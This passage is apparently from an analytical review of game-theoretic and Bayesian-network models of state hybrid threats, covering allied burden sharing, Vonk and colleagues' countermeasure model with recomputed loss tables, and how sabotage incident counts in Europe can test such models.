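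A two-level example shows what consistency means. Suppose attacks would cause losses of 90 without any defence, and each unit of spending prevents one unit of loss. The government spends half of the losses it observes. A budget of 30 leaves losses of 60, and half of 60 is 30, so the two levels agree. If the government starts with no budget, it sees losses of 90 and spends 45, then sees losses of 45 and spends 22.5, and eventually settles at 30. A government that spent one and a half times its losses would have a consistent budget of 54, but it would never settle there because each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Proving that a consistent budget exists therefore does not show that a government will reach it.

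Layering saves work because each level receives only a summary of the level below, but it also hides whatever the summary leaves out. A cyberattack on a hospital could count as a success at the tactical level and still cross the threshold for war by killing patients. If one of the levels is a repeated game, it may also have many equilibria, and the modeller has to decide which one to pass to the level above.

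Yang and Zhu illustrate the framework with RedCyber, an invented Chinese cyber campaign against Taiwan. Chinese hackers first probe Taiwanese networks, while Taiwan plants fake passwords to expose them. Yang and Zhu model this phase as a signalling game, in which moves reveal or conceal information. Malware then causes local power cuts, a flood of traffic blocks emergency websites, and forged outage maps spread panic. Taiwan responds by splitting its grid into sections that can run alone. This exchange is modelled as a sequential game. As elections approach, China moves first and Taiwan reacts with limited resources. Yang and Zhu treat the weekly data leaks and payment failures that follow as a repeated game.

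The scenario shows well how one campaign can combine several kinds of conflict. But it assigns no payoffs to its phases and computes no equilibrium, so it does not predict what either side would do. Yang and Zhu suggest calibrating the framework with real incidents, such as the cutting of undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands in February 2023, though this would require estimating many values from those incidents. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist of the decisions that a single game leaves out.

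### Who pays for shared defence

Simplified models usually leave out allies as well. When several states benefit from the same defence, each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a shared intelligence centre costs 10 and is worth 9, 6 and 3 to three allies. Its total value to them is 18, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer the other two to pay.

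The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed that each member pay in proportion to its benefit. The three allies would then pay 5, 3.33 and 1.67, and all would gain. But each has a reason to understate its benefit. If the first ally claimed that the centre was worth only 3 to it, its bill would fall from 5 to 2.50. HCSS's *Defence burden sharing in Europe a burden in itself* describes research that avoids this by basing the shares on each country's GDP and its distance from Moscow, which no government can misreport very far. Distance is probably a poor measure of the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation, though it is a sensible one for tanks.

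Measuring what each ally contributes is difficult too. Balcaen and colleagues consider existing burden-sharing models ill-suited to hybrid threats, and extend one beyond the military to the whole of government. In a model that counts only military contributions, a country that invests mainly in civilian protection would look like a free-rider.

In an extension of the Lotto game, allies can also push attacks onto one another. Suppose a challenger with 1 unit of resources faces two allies with 1 unit each, and can win value worth 1.1 from ally A and 1 from ally B. The challenger does best to send everything against A, which keeps half of its 1.1, or 0.55. If A gives up 0.2 of the value, for instance by abandoning a disputed gas project, B becomes the better target. A then keeps the remaining 0.9, while B falls from 1 to 0.5. Paarporn and Marden prove that such concessions can benefit the ally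 that makes them, though in this example the two allies' total falls from 1.55 to 1.4.

An ally can also gain by giving resources away. Suppose the challenger has 200 units, A has 98 and B has 2, and the stakes are equally valuable in both countries. A keeps 28% of what it has at stake and B keeps 4%. If A gives B 10 units, the challenger does best by moving about 29 units from attacking A to attacking B. A then keeps 30% and B keeps 11%. A rich ally may therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a weak neighbour's defences, provided the challenger can see the improvement and shifts its effort in response.

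### Agreeing on a response

Besides paying for defence, allies have to agree on when to retaliate, and hybrid attacks give them many grounds for disagreement. *Transatlantic Security Institutions and Hybrid Threats Adaptation Gaps and Policy Imperatives* (2025) notes that a severed cable can look like an accident with an anchor, and arson by recruited agents can look like ordinary crime. It adds that NATO designed its mutual defence clause in 1949 with Soviet tank formations in mind.

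NATO decides by consensus among 32 members. If each supported a response with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 32 would agree only 19% of the time. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, since allies share intelligence and influence one another, but even a few doubtful members can prevent agreement. In the repeated game, deterrence depends on the chance that the alliance both identifies the challenger and acts. If the alliance identifies the challenger 90% of the time but then agrees to act only half the time, the combined chance is 45%. That is below the 50% needed for deterrence in the original example, so the challenger attacks.

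Allies also take time to agree. If they need two extra rounds to reach a decision, the challenger gives less weight to the loss they impose because it comes later. The combined chance that the challenger is identified and the allies act would then have to rise from 0.5 to 0.78 to compensate.

A smaller group can sometimes deter more than the whole alliance. Suppose ten of the 32 members could impose 40% of the full punishment on their own. If each had the same 0.95 probability of agreeing, all ten would agree 60% of the time, so the challenger could expect 24% of the full punishment, compared with 19% from the whole alliance. The whole alliance deters more if members usually agree with one another. If they all shared a single judgement, the whole alliance would act as often as the ten and punish two and a half times as hard.

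## Putting uncertain effects into the model

Most of the examples so far use assumed numbers. In practice, a defence ministry may not know whether a new security law would halve the damage from a cyberattack or barely reduce it, or whether the law would affect a rival's decisions. Statisticians handle this uncertainty with Bayesian networks, but these treat a rival's behaviour as something to forecast, like the weather. Vonk and colleagues combine such a network with a game, so that one model can include both uncertain effects and a rival that makes choices.

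### Forecasting a rival with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows link uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is running a hostile campaign. The probability of a major power cut is 60% if there is a campaign and 10% if there isn't. After a power cut, the probability of a campaign rises to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%. A computer can repeat this calculation through a network of dozens of quantities, starting from whatever evidence is available.

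*Hybrid Conflict Modeling* (Balaban and Mielniczek, 2018) builds a Bayesian network for hybrid conflict and applies it to Russia's operations in Ukraine. It starts with nine factors, including the attacker's aims, the intensity of its attacks, the damage to each side and the perceived danger of conventional war. These factors form eight feedback loops. In one of them, damage weakens the target's defences, so the target does less harm to the attacker, which keeps more of its capabilities and can do more damage. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the paper uses a dynamic one, which repeats the network for each phase of a conflict and lets one phase influence the next.

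One network model uses estimates of the probability that Ukraine was suffering high damage in each of four areas during nine phases of the conflict. In politics and diplomacy, this probability is 0.1 in the first phase, when the attacker builds networks of loyal media. It rises to 0.6 in the fourth, when protests and sabotage begin, and to 0.95 in the last. The model then infers the attacker's aims from the damage. The results show few signs of hostility in the first three phases and clear signs in the next three. In the last three, the threat to Ukraine's territory grows and the attacks shift towards open intervention.

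This matches the view of András Rácz, whose account of the conflict Balaban and Mielniczek used. He holds that nobody can tell ordinary influence-building from preparation for an attack until the attack starts. But Balaban and Mielniczek chose all the probabilities in the tables themselves and estimated the damage from a history of how the conflict had escalated. Because these inputs rise from phase to phase, the estimate of hostility was almost bound to rise too. They acknowledge that the example does not test the model's predictive power.

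A network of this kind also does not model a rival's choices. Suppose the ministry in the first example strengthens its grid, so that a hostile campaign causes a major power cut with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. In the network, the overall chance of a power cut falls from 20% to 12%, but the chance of a campaign stays at 20%, although the neighbour might give up or attack undersea cables instead. Balaban and Mielniczek let the perceived danger of war reduce the intensity of attacks one phase later. However, they set the probabilities of this reaction in advance, so it would not change if the attacker's costs or aims did.

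### Adding decisions and payoffs

An influence diagram adds decisions and payoffs to the chance events in a Bayesian network. The ordinary form has one decision-maker, and the multi-agent form has several, each with its own payoffs. Vonk's doctoral thesis, *From inference to influence* (2026), compares what experts have to supply for each kind of model.

| Model | How it treats the rival | What experts supply |
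|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | as a probability | probabilities for everything, including both sides' actions |
| Influence diagram | as a probability | probabilities for the rival's actions and for chance events, and the defender's payoffs |
| Multi-agent influence diagram | as a decision-maker | probabilities for chance events, and both sides' payoffs |

The multi-agent form computes how likely the rival is to attack, so experts don't have to guess. They must instead specify what the rival wants and what it would lose by attacking, which are often the things governments know least about.

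An example from the thesis shows why the arrows matter. A state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it can issue an explicit warning or a vague one. Its rival then decides whether to attack. The rival loses 1,000 by attacking a strong state, gains 1 by attacking a weak one and loses 1 by holding back. The state gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is weak and the rival attacks. In one equilibrium, the state issues explicit warnings only when it is strong, and the rival attacks only when the state is weak. An explicit warning is therefore never followed by an attack, and a state that issues one gets 1.

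Now suppose the state's allies force it to issue an explicit warning whether it is strong or weak. The rival still attacks a weak state, so the average payoff falls to 0. An analyst with only the earlier record of warnings and attacks could easily have concluded that warnings work, when strength caused both the warnings and the peace. The diagram shows this as two arrows from strength, one to the warning and one to the attack. Vonk and colleagues' model of hybrid threats avoids the problem because nothing in it influences the defender's choice of measure.

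### One measure, one possible attack

In the model, a defender chooses a countermeasure, and a challenger then decides whether to attack. The damage depends on both decisions. The defender's loss is the damage plus the cost of its countermeasure, while the challenger's payoff is the damage minus the cost of the attack. Each dollar of damage therefore counts as a dollar of gain for the challenger. This assumption is convenient, but a challenger that wants to spread alarm may care much more about media coverage than about the cost of repairs.

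Damage comes in three sizes, severe (θ₁), substantial (θ₂) and negligible (θ₃), depending largely on how well the defender detects the attack and recovers from it. Each measure has its own probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three sizes. If the measure costs c and an attack follows it with probability q, the defender's expected loss is

c + q(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃).

In the version with estimated responses, experts supply q for each measure, and the defender chooses the measure with the smallest expected loss. This version is an ordinary influence diagram. It developed from a study, described in HCSS's *ICMCIS presentation by Maarten Vonk*, that used only a Bayesian network.

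In the strategic version, the challenger decides for itself, so the model no longer needs q. Backward induction starts with the challenger, which attacks if its expected gain exceeds the cost k of attacking:

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ > k.

The defender works out how the challenger would respond to each measure and chooses the measure that minimizes its own loss. With five measures plus inaction, the version with estimated responses needs 26 numbers and the strategic version needs 21. The model is this small because it has only one kind of attack, which either happens or does not.

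### Numbers from seven analysts

The scenario is a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power grids and ports. The defender can share intelligence with allies, strengthen cyber resilience across society, launch offensive cyber operations, restrict the rival's access to its market, publicly warn of retaliation, or do nothing. Experts chose the five measures from a longer list based on real operations and published research.

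Vonk and colleagues turned initial estimates from the literature into probability distributions, which show how likely each possible value is. Seven junior analysts with a background in strategic studies looked at charts of these distributions and adjusted them once. This was a small version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. A single adjustment gives people little chance to move away from the figures they saw first. Vonk and colleagues call their experiments "semi-synthetic" because they had no rigorous way to construct the distributions. They recommend using better methods to collect estimates and involving policymakers themselves.

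A computer then drew a value for each input independently and repeated this 1,000 times to produce 1,000 scenarios. In reality the inputs are probably related, since a government that spends more on resilience should usually get more protection. The distribution for severe damage has a mean of $1 billion and a standard deviation of $300 million, so damage above $2 billion would appear less than once in 2,000 draws. The experiments therefore provide almost no information about rare catastrophes, which may worry a government most.

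### Which measure ranks first?

Using estimated responses, Vonk and colleagues report that market restrictions rank first more often than any other option, despite their high cost. Resilience consistently does well. Warnings and offensive operations are sometimes among the best measures and sometimes among the worst, because they achieve little if the challenger ignores them. Inaction very rarely ranks first.

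Readers can check this ranking using the input distributions in the appendix, which Vonk reprints in the thesis. With intelligence sharing, for example, an attack does severe damage with an average probability of 1/6, substantial damage with 1/3 and negligible damage with 1/2. These levels of damage average about $1 billion, $100 million and $4 million, so the expected damage is $202 million per attack. An attack follows half the time, and the measure costs $150 million, so the expected total loss is about $250 million. The same calculation gives these results for every option, in millions of dollars.

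| Option | Cost | Chance of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 150 | 0.50 | 202 | 250 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0.50 | 630 | 315 |
| Cyber resilience | 300 | 0.33 | 221 | 375 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 250 | 0.45 | 368 | 415 |
| Market restrictions | 400 | 0.20 | 119 | 425 |
| Public warnings | 500 | 0.17 | 630 | 605 |

Market restrictions rank fifth of the six options, and inaction ranks second. Market restrictions reduce the average loss from attacks the most, from $315 million to $24 million, but they cost about $400 million, which is more than the $291 million they save. Random variation cannot explain why the reported ranking is different. The cost of market restrictions rarely differs from $400 million by more than $100 million, so they would beat intelligence sharing in only a few per cent of scenarios.

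An ambiguity in the appendix does not explain it either. The study defines q as the probability that the challenger attacks, but for four of the measures the appendix describes q as the probability that the measure dissuades the challenger from attacking. Market restrictions have an average q of 0.2, so under the appendix's description the challenger would attack 80% of the time instead of 20%. That raises the expected loss from market restrictions to about $495 million, but they still rank fifth.

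The printed formula for the best measure adds the measure's cost, while the text subtracts it, which may help explain the reported ranking. If the simulation had also added costs, then at average values public warnings would come first, market restrictions would rise to second place and inaction would fall to last. That is closer to the reported ranking but not the same, and the plus sign may be a misprint. The simulation may also have used different inputs from the printed ones. Vonk and colleagues have made their code public, which should show which calculation produced the ranking.

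Based on the printed inputs, market restrictions appear to become a better choice than intelligence sharing once a severe attack would do more than about $3.8 billion of damage, if everything else stays the same. A government that fears an attack of that size might reasonably choose them, but that much damage is far outside the range of the 1,000 scenarios.

Vonk and colleagues put more weight on the general characteristics of the measures than on individual rankings, and they expect better estimates to change the rankings. They also take the high cost of the top measure as support for Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts's claim that hybrid threats exhaust the defender economically. The inputs printed in the paper offer little support for this, since the option with the smallest expected loss is the cheapest of the five measures.

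### When the challenger chooses

Vonk and colleagues solved the strategic version for the same 1,000 scenarios and counted the outcomes. Intelligence sharing was also the main result here.

| Measure the defender chooses | Attack follows | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 15 | 697 |
| Market restrictions | 0 | 110 |
| Cyber resilience | 1 | 98 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 3 | 76 |
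| Public warnings | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

The defender shares intelligence in 712 scenarios, and the challenger does not attack in 981. Vonk and colleagues explain that a defender that knows the challenger's payoffs can pick the least burdensome measure that will deter the challenger. If intelligence sharing and market restrictions would each be enough, the defender shares intelligence. If nothing would deter the challenger, the defender still tends to share intelligence to limit the damage.

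How often the challenger attacks depends on the cost of attacking, k, but neither the article nor the thesis gives a distribution for k. The average damages in the earlier table show how much this matters. All figures are in millions of dollars and exclude the few million of damage that the model includes even without an attack.

| Cost of attacking | Measures that deter | Defender's best choice | Attack? | Defender's loss |
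|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | intelligence sharing | yes | 352 |
| 150 | market restrictions | intelligence sharing | yes | 352 |
| 250 | intelligence sharing, resilience, market restrictions | intelligence sharing | no | 150 |
| 700 | all, including inaction | inaction | no | 0 |

When attacking costs the challenger 150, market restrictions would deter it, but the defender does better to share intelligence and accept the attack. The defender then loses 352, whereas imposing the restrictions would lose it 400.

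Attacks almost never occur in the published results, which implies that attacking usually cost the challenger at least a couple of hundred million dollars. That seems high for a cyberattack, even though Vonk and colleagues count political costs and the risk of escalation as well as money. It also conflicts with the common view that hybrid attacks are cheap to launch. If attacks cost the challenger $50 million, intelligence sharing would still be the best choice at average values, but an attack would nearly always follow. The 981 peaceful outcomes can't be read as a forecast, because they depend on this high cost and because real attacks on infrastructure are common.

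Intelligence sharing also works differently in the two versions. In the first, Vonk and colleagues leave the chance of attack at one half, the same as under inaction, because a government does not tell a rival that it is sharing intelligence. In the second, the challenger sees the measure and knows how much damage it prevents before deciding whether to attack. Nearly all of the 697 successes come from this change.

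Suppose attacking costs 250 and the challenger is unaware of the intelligence sharing. It expects to do 630 of damage, so it attacks. The defender then loses 352, more than the 300 that visible resilience measures would cost and that would have deterred the attack. A government that wants intelligence sharing to deter attacks would have to reveal at least some of the sharing, and the model includes no cost for doing so.

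### A challenger that cannot be punished

The defender never chooses public warnings in the strategic version. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that threats fail. Vonk and colleagues give warnings the same distribution of damage as inaction, since a warning does not protect a power station. The challenger's payoff depends only on the damage and on a cost of attacking that is the same whatever the defender does. Because the payoff has no separate term for punishment, a warning can make an attack less attractive only when the random draws happen to give warnings and inaction different values. Warnings also cost $500 million on average.

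The same limit applies to offensive cyber operations. Vonk and colleagues describe them as a mixture of denial and punishment, but in the strategic version they can deter only by reducing the damage from an attack. This limit is specific to this model. Other influence diagrams can include punishment, such as the loss of 1,000 from attacking a strong state in the thesis example about warnings.

A modeller would add punishment here by subtracting the expected harm of retaliation from the challenger's gain. Suppose an attack on an unprotected defender does 630 of damage and costs the challenger 250. The challenger's net gain is then 380, so a warning deters only if the expected punishment exceeds 380. If the defender would identify the challenger and retaliate half the time, the retaliation must do more than 760 of harm.

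Even an effective warning would be unattractive at a cost of 500. Vonk and colleagues include the cost of a risky escalation in that figure, and in their model the defender incurs it whether or not an attack occurs. But if a threat deters the attack, the defender never has to carry it out. If issuing the warning cost 20, and the defender incurred the cost of escalation only after an attack, a warning that deterred the challenger would cost 20, far less than intelligence sharing.

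The model cannot show whether the challenger would believe the warning, because it lacks a third move in which the defender decides whether to retaliate after an attack. The small game at the start includes such a move.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis tests which inputs affect a model's result by changing them. Vonk and colleagues ran one on the version with estimated responses, using SHAP, a method that divides the change in a model's output among its inputs. The probability that the challenger attacks has the most influence for five of the six options. For the sixth, resilience, cost matters more. They conclude that even a slightly better understanding of how a rival responds to countermeasures could greatly improve judgements about which measures work.

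The conclusion is plausible, but the inputs printed in the appendix don't always support it. For offensive operations, a typical variation (one standard deviation) in the probability of attack changes the expected loss by about $100 million, compared with $30 million for a typical variation in cost. For market restrictions, the probability of attack changes the expected loss by about $14 million and the cost by $50 million, yet the published analysis ranks the probability first. This may be because the sensitivity analysis varied the inputs over wider ranges than those in the appendix. Any such ranking depends on how uncertain the modeller makes each input, so a planner should check these ranges before deciding what to study further.

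### Not knowing the rival's payoffs

The 1,000 scenarios differ, but payoffs are certain within each one. In the strategic version, the defender knows exactly what the challenger would lose by attacking and how much damage to expect. A real government has to choose before it knows which scenario it is in, and the measure that wins most often may be the wrong choice.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that attacking costs the challenger 700 and a 40% chance that it costs 250. If the cost is 700, the challenger will not attack even an unprotected defender, so inaction is the defender's best choice. If the cost is 250, inaction leads to a loss of 630 for the defender, while intelligence sharing would prevent the attack at a cost of 150. Inaction is therefore the best choice in 60% of scenarios, but its average loss is 252. Intelligence sharing costs 150 in every case, so a government that does not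 know the challenger's cost should choose it.

A modeller can represent this doubt by treating the challenger's payoffs as private information. Vonk gives an example in which the challenger has a one-in-four chance of being vulnerable to retaliation and is otherwise protected against it. In one equilibrium, the defender is ready to retaliate, so the vulnerable type holds back and the protected type attacks. In another, the defender is bluffing and both types attack. The experts would have to estimate the payoffs and probability of each type, which is harder than estimating a single set of payoffs.

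The same approach can put a value on better knowledge of a rival. In the example with two possible attack costs, a government that could find out which one applied would do nothing in 60% of cases and share intelligence in the rest. Its average loss would be $60 million instead of $150 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $90 million for the information, more than half the cost of sharing intelligence. If the chance of the higher attack cost were 5% instead of 60%, the information would be worth only $7.5 million, because the government would almost always share intelligence anyway.

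## Checking a model against recorded attacks

A rival's past attacks are the obvious source of better information about its payoffs. Several organisations now count suspected Russian operations in Europe, and at least one study has matched game-theoretic models to real cyber crises. But a model can agree with the record without having passed a real test, and the record depends on what victims notice and choose to reveal.

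### What counts as a test

Testing a model requires a prediction that could turn out wrong and data that the modeller did not use to choose the payoffs. Suppose a modeller sees that a challenger attacked a power grid, infers that the attack was worth more than it cost, and enters a gain of 5 and a cost of 3. The model then predicts the attack, but only because the payoffs were chosen to fit it. If the modeller also predicts that attacks will stop once new defences reduce the gain below 3, records from the next few years can prove that prediction wrong.

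Few of the models so far have been checked against recorded attacks. In Vonk and colleagues' model, for example, the 981 scenarios without an attack follow from assumed inputs rather than records of attacks. Gannon and colleagues came closer by comparing Russian interventions in places where the risk of a NATO response differed.

Predictions that come as probabilities are harder to test. Cole reports scenarios for 2027 from Dragonfly, a risk intelligence firm, which gives a 40% probability to frequent low-level sabotage without direct military escalation between states, and 25% to sabotage that provokes a European response, such as cyber counter-strikes. Whether or not the first scenario happens, the result can't refute the 40% forecast. The usual solution is to score many forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and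 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over dozens of forecasts, a game-theoretic model should beat both the constant 50% guess and the rule that next year will look like this year.

### What the records contain

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built a dataset for comparing the frequency, intensity and effects of cyber incidents between states. Because it covers many pairs of states, researchers can compare rivals that often attack each other with rivals that rarely do.

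The available counts of physical attacks in Europe agree on the early trend but diverge later. Jones (2025) found in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* that Russian attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and Dragonfly's count rose from 59 to 177. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, reported in November 2026 that sabotage had risen 16% in the year to September. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11.

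The Insider also gives these figures as shares of everything the IISS recorded, and the shares imply that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) confirms that the total fell while sabotage rose, and warns that the total covers more than sabotage.

| Count | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | January to August 2025 | about 120 |
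| Dragonfly | January to August 2026 | 194 |
| IISS | year to September 2025 | about 100 |
| IISS | year to September 2026 | about 90 |

Dragonfly therefore counts more than twice as many incidents in eight months as the IISS does in twelve, and its total is rising while the IISS total is falling. Definitions explain part of the gap. Over a third of Dragonfly's incidents in 2026 involve stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, some of which may have crossed the border by accident. Without them, its 2026 count is below 130, and the reported increase of 62% would shrink to at most 8% if the 2025 count contained no stray drones.

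A check also depends on which incidents the dataset includes. *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) presents a map of six months of incidents, plotted by journalists from 17 public broadcasters. The map leaves out cyberattacks and disinformation, according to h.ua's *Журналісти створили карту гібридних атак, пов’язаних із Росією* (2026), so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a challenger has switched between those methods and sabotage. The IISS widened its dataset after an earlier study in 2025, so anyone comparing the new figures with the old ones could mistake a change of definition for a change in Russian behaviour.

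The counts of the most violent attacks are also small. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, but if the underlying rate had not changed, 21 attacks would still show an increase at least that large about 9% of the time. For the 15 incidents with explosives, the probability is about 6%. Chance is a poor explanation for both increases together, but these calculations assume that attacks are independent, and often they are not. Lithuanian police, for instance, have linked arson attacks on Starlink satellite stations in three EU countries to the same group.

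### Attacks that nobody sees

An incident enters the record only after somebody notices the damage, recognises it as deliberate, connects it to a state and makes the finding public. A change at any of these steps changes the number of recorded attacks, even if the challenger does nothing differently.

| | Attacks | Share detected | Attacks in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40% | 40 |
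| After | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In this example, the defender has halved the number of attacks, but the number recorded has not changed, so an analyst who relied on the record would conclude that deterrence had failed. If the number of attacks had stayed at 100 while detection doubled, 80 would have been recorded, and the same analyst would have reported a dangerous escalation. When a government invests in detection and deterrence at the same time, its count of recorded attacks is likely to be misleading.

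Two overlapping lists can help to estimate how many attacks are missing from both. Suppose one compiler finds 40 attacks and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second compiler found 12 of the 40 attacks on the first list, or 30%. If the second compiler also found 30% of all attacks, there were 100 in total. This estimate is unreliable if the lists are not independent. Two compilers who read the same news reports will find the same well-publicised attacks, and if the overlap rises to 24, the estimate falls to 50. Lists from a police force and a private security company would probably work better than two lists from newspapers.

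Researchers could also concentrate on attacks that are hard to overlook, such as explosions on railway lines, but investigators would still need time to establish who was responsible. In May 2024, a fire destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping complex in Warsaw, which housed about 1,400 shops and service outlets. The Polish authorities took a year to announce that Russian intelligence had ordered it. The latest months in any dataset are therefore incomplete, and an apparent fall in attacks during those months may disappear as investigations finish. Investigators can also mistake ordinary fires for attacks. If they examine 1,000 ordinary warehouse fires in a year when fear of sabotage is high, and wrongly blame a foreign state for 1% of them, they add ten false attacks to the record.

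### Payoffs for real cyber crises

In *Strategic analysis of cyber conflicts* (Security and Defence Quarterly, 2025), Çalışkan applies game theory to six crises, including the attacks on Estonia in 2007, the Stuxnet attack on Iran and Russian interference in the 2016 American election. For each crisis, Çalışkan lists the players and their strategies, assigns payoffs and looks for Nash equilibria.

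The payoffs come from a formula. An operation gets a score from 0 to 10 for its impact, its strategic value, the retaliation it provoked and its collateral damage, which includes any international backlash. Its success gets a score from 0 to 1. Then

payoff = (impact × success × strategic value)/10 − (retaliation + collateral damage)/20,

which Çalışkan rescales to run from −3 to +3.

The formula gives deterrence by punishment almost no weight. Its first part can reach 10, but the harshest possible retaliation subtracts only 0.5. An operation with impact 6, success 0.8 and strategic value 5 scores 2.4 before rescaling if nobody retaliates, and 1.9 if the victim retaliates as harshly as possible. A model with these weights would predict that most attackers ignore threats, regardless of what happened in the recorded incidents.

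The payoffs are best treated as assumptions. Some of the underlying facts are measurements, such as the roughly 1,000 centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, but turning them into a score out of ten and choosing the weights are both matters of judgement. The article bases strategic value on what an operation achieved, whereas an attacker has to decide based on what it expects to achieve. A game also needs payoffs for the options that nobody chose, and incident reports don't contain those. Some of the facts are doubtful too, since the article supports its account of a Venezuelan attack on Brazil's power grid in 2015 with a publication from 2013.

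The results are hard to interpret. In a summary table, the American case in the Middle East, which must be Stuxnet, scores −3, the worst possible score. Çalışkan takes this as the payoff of the United States and as a sign of the limits of offensive strategies, but also credits the attack with delaying Iran's nuclear programme by several years. According to the table's heading, however, the payoffs are those of the second country in each pair. If the heading is right, the −3 is Iran's payoff, which makes more sense, and it doesn't support the conclusion about the United States.

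The same table lists a Nash equilibrium in only one of eight rows, and Çalışkan concludes that cyber conflict is unstable. Since every finite game has an equilibrium, the other seven rows presumably show that the states' actual choices were not in equilibrium. If so, the theory's prediction that states would play an equilibrium failed in those seven rows, and incorrect payoffs are at least as likely an explanation as instability in cyber conflict.

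Çalışkan's main findings are that aggressors often deny responsibility and that victims tend to retaliate harshly. The first is true of many hybrid attacks, but Çalışkan was almost certain to find it because the study selected well-known covert operations. The second is more interesting because the cases could have contradicted it, but the evidence is mostly against it. According to the article itself, Estonia's case led to better cyber defence and a NATO research centre, Brazil's to investment in protection, and South Africa's to public awareness campaigns. In *War Without End*, a study of Russian operations across Europe, Greene, Kagan and colleagues (2026) write that victims have "almost never" answered with decisive retaliation.

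### One pattern, several explanations

Even a perfect record of attacks would leave room for disagreement about which model is right, because different models can predict the same attacks. Mattelaer, in *Making Russia Fear Escalation Again*, argues that NATO's success in preventing a conventional attack has encouraged Moscow to escalate below that threshold. Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts's model predicts this, but so does any model in which a challenger wants to invade but is deterred.

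The recent shift towards arson and explosives has at least five possible explanations. In *The Danger of Standing Still*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Burchell (2026) accepts that setbacks in Ukraine play a part but also sees Russia as increasingly emboldened. According to *Meanwhile in Ukraine*, some devices had timed or remote detonators, which suggests more specialised recruits. Each explanation implies other evidence that an investigator could look for.

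| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| Russia fears retaliation less | The most violent attacks follow weak responses |
| Milder methods failed to stop aid to Ukraine | Violence rises most in countries that send or carry the aid |
| Better defences blocked other methods | Other kinds of attack fall where defences improved |
| Recruits became more skilled | Better devices appear wherever those recruits work |
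| Police recognise more cases | Minor and failed attacks rise more than serious ones |

The incidents are concentrated in Poland and Germany, through which much of the aid to Ukraine passes. This fits the second explanation but does not rule out the others.

Changes in a defender's policy can narrow the choice of model. On 15 November 2025, an explosive charge damaged a railway near the Polish village of Mika, on a route that carries supplies towards Ukraine. Poland then sent troops to guard its railways and closed Russia's remaining consulate, in Gdańsk. The IISS figures imply about 22 incidents in Poland from September to December 2025 (5.5 a month) and 6 in August and September 2026 (3 a month). In the rest of Europe, the rate hardly changed between the two periods, going from 9.8 a month to 9.5.

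This comparison is better than looking at Poland alone, because a general decline in Russian activity would have shown up elsewhere too. It suggests that the Polish measures may have worked. But six incidents is a small number, and a drop that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The IISS also singled out these periods as peaks of activity, the first centred on Poland, so some decline there was likely anyway. Even if the measures worked, the figures do not show whether the troops made attacks harder or the closure worsened the consequences for Russia.

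Such comparisons can easily mislead, as the figures on arrests show. Dragonfly's figures since January 2022 include 100 incidents and 89 arrests in the Baltic states, compared with 210 incidents and 69 arrests in Germany, France and the United Kingdom together. The Baltic states therefore had more arrests per incident, but also roughly 17 times as many incidents per inhabitant. This does not prove that arrests fail to deter Russia, because the Baltic states are also closer to Russia and may recognise more attacks. A better reason to doubt that arrests deter Russia is that retaliation in the models hurts the challenger, whereas an arrest mainly hurts a recruit, who may not know who ordered the attack and whom Russia can replace.

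Documents about decisions would be more informative than any count of attacks, as the recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings were for Iraq. But the IISS thinks the Kremlin probably sets the priorities and leaves operations to the intelligence services, so an order to burn down one warehouse could show why that target was chosen without showing why the campaign had become more violent.

### Exercises with officials

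Researchers can also watch people make the kinds of decisions the models describe. Students have played bargaining games in laboratories, but officials are more like the decision-makers in the models. Rusinaitė's *Turning strategy into praxis*, the 2025 Hybrid CoE paper, draws on seven tabletop exercises held between 2021 and 2023, in which more than 200 practitioners planned responses to hybrid threats.

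The exercises were meant for training, so Rusinaitė offers lessons rather than test results. To test a model, an organiser would have to assign teams at random to different conditions, such as a clear threshold and a vague one, and compare their choices. Seven exercises would barely be enough. If each of the four teams with a clear threshold retaliated more than any of the three with a vague one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 35, and a more mixed result would prove little. Western officials who play Russia also mainly reveal what they themselves think of Russia, so exercises are a better test of a model's assumptions about the defender than of those about the attacker.

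The behaviour of officials poses problems for several models. Officials from security ministries leaned towards punishment, while an economics ministry, whose job is to promote trade, may resist restrictions on exports. The defender's payoffs therefore depend on which officials make the decision. Officials also misjudged matters outside their own field. Some thought a weapons system would take a couple of months to acquire when it can take years, so modellers risk errors if they get all their numbers from a few experts.

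Rusinaitė also gives a reason to doubt models in which the challenger sees the defences before it attacks. Much of the protection against threats such as foreign corruption networks comes from police, public administrators and investigative journalists, and governments seldom reveal it to a rival.

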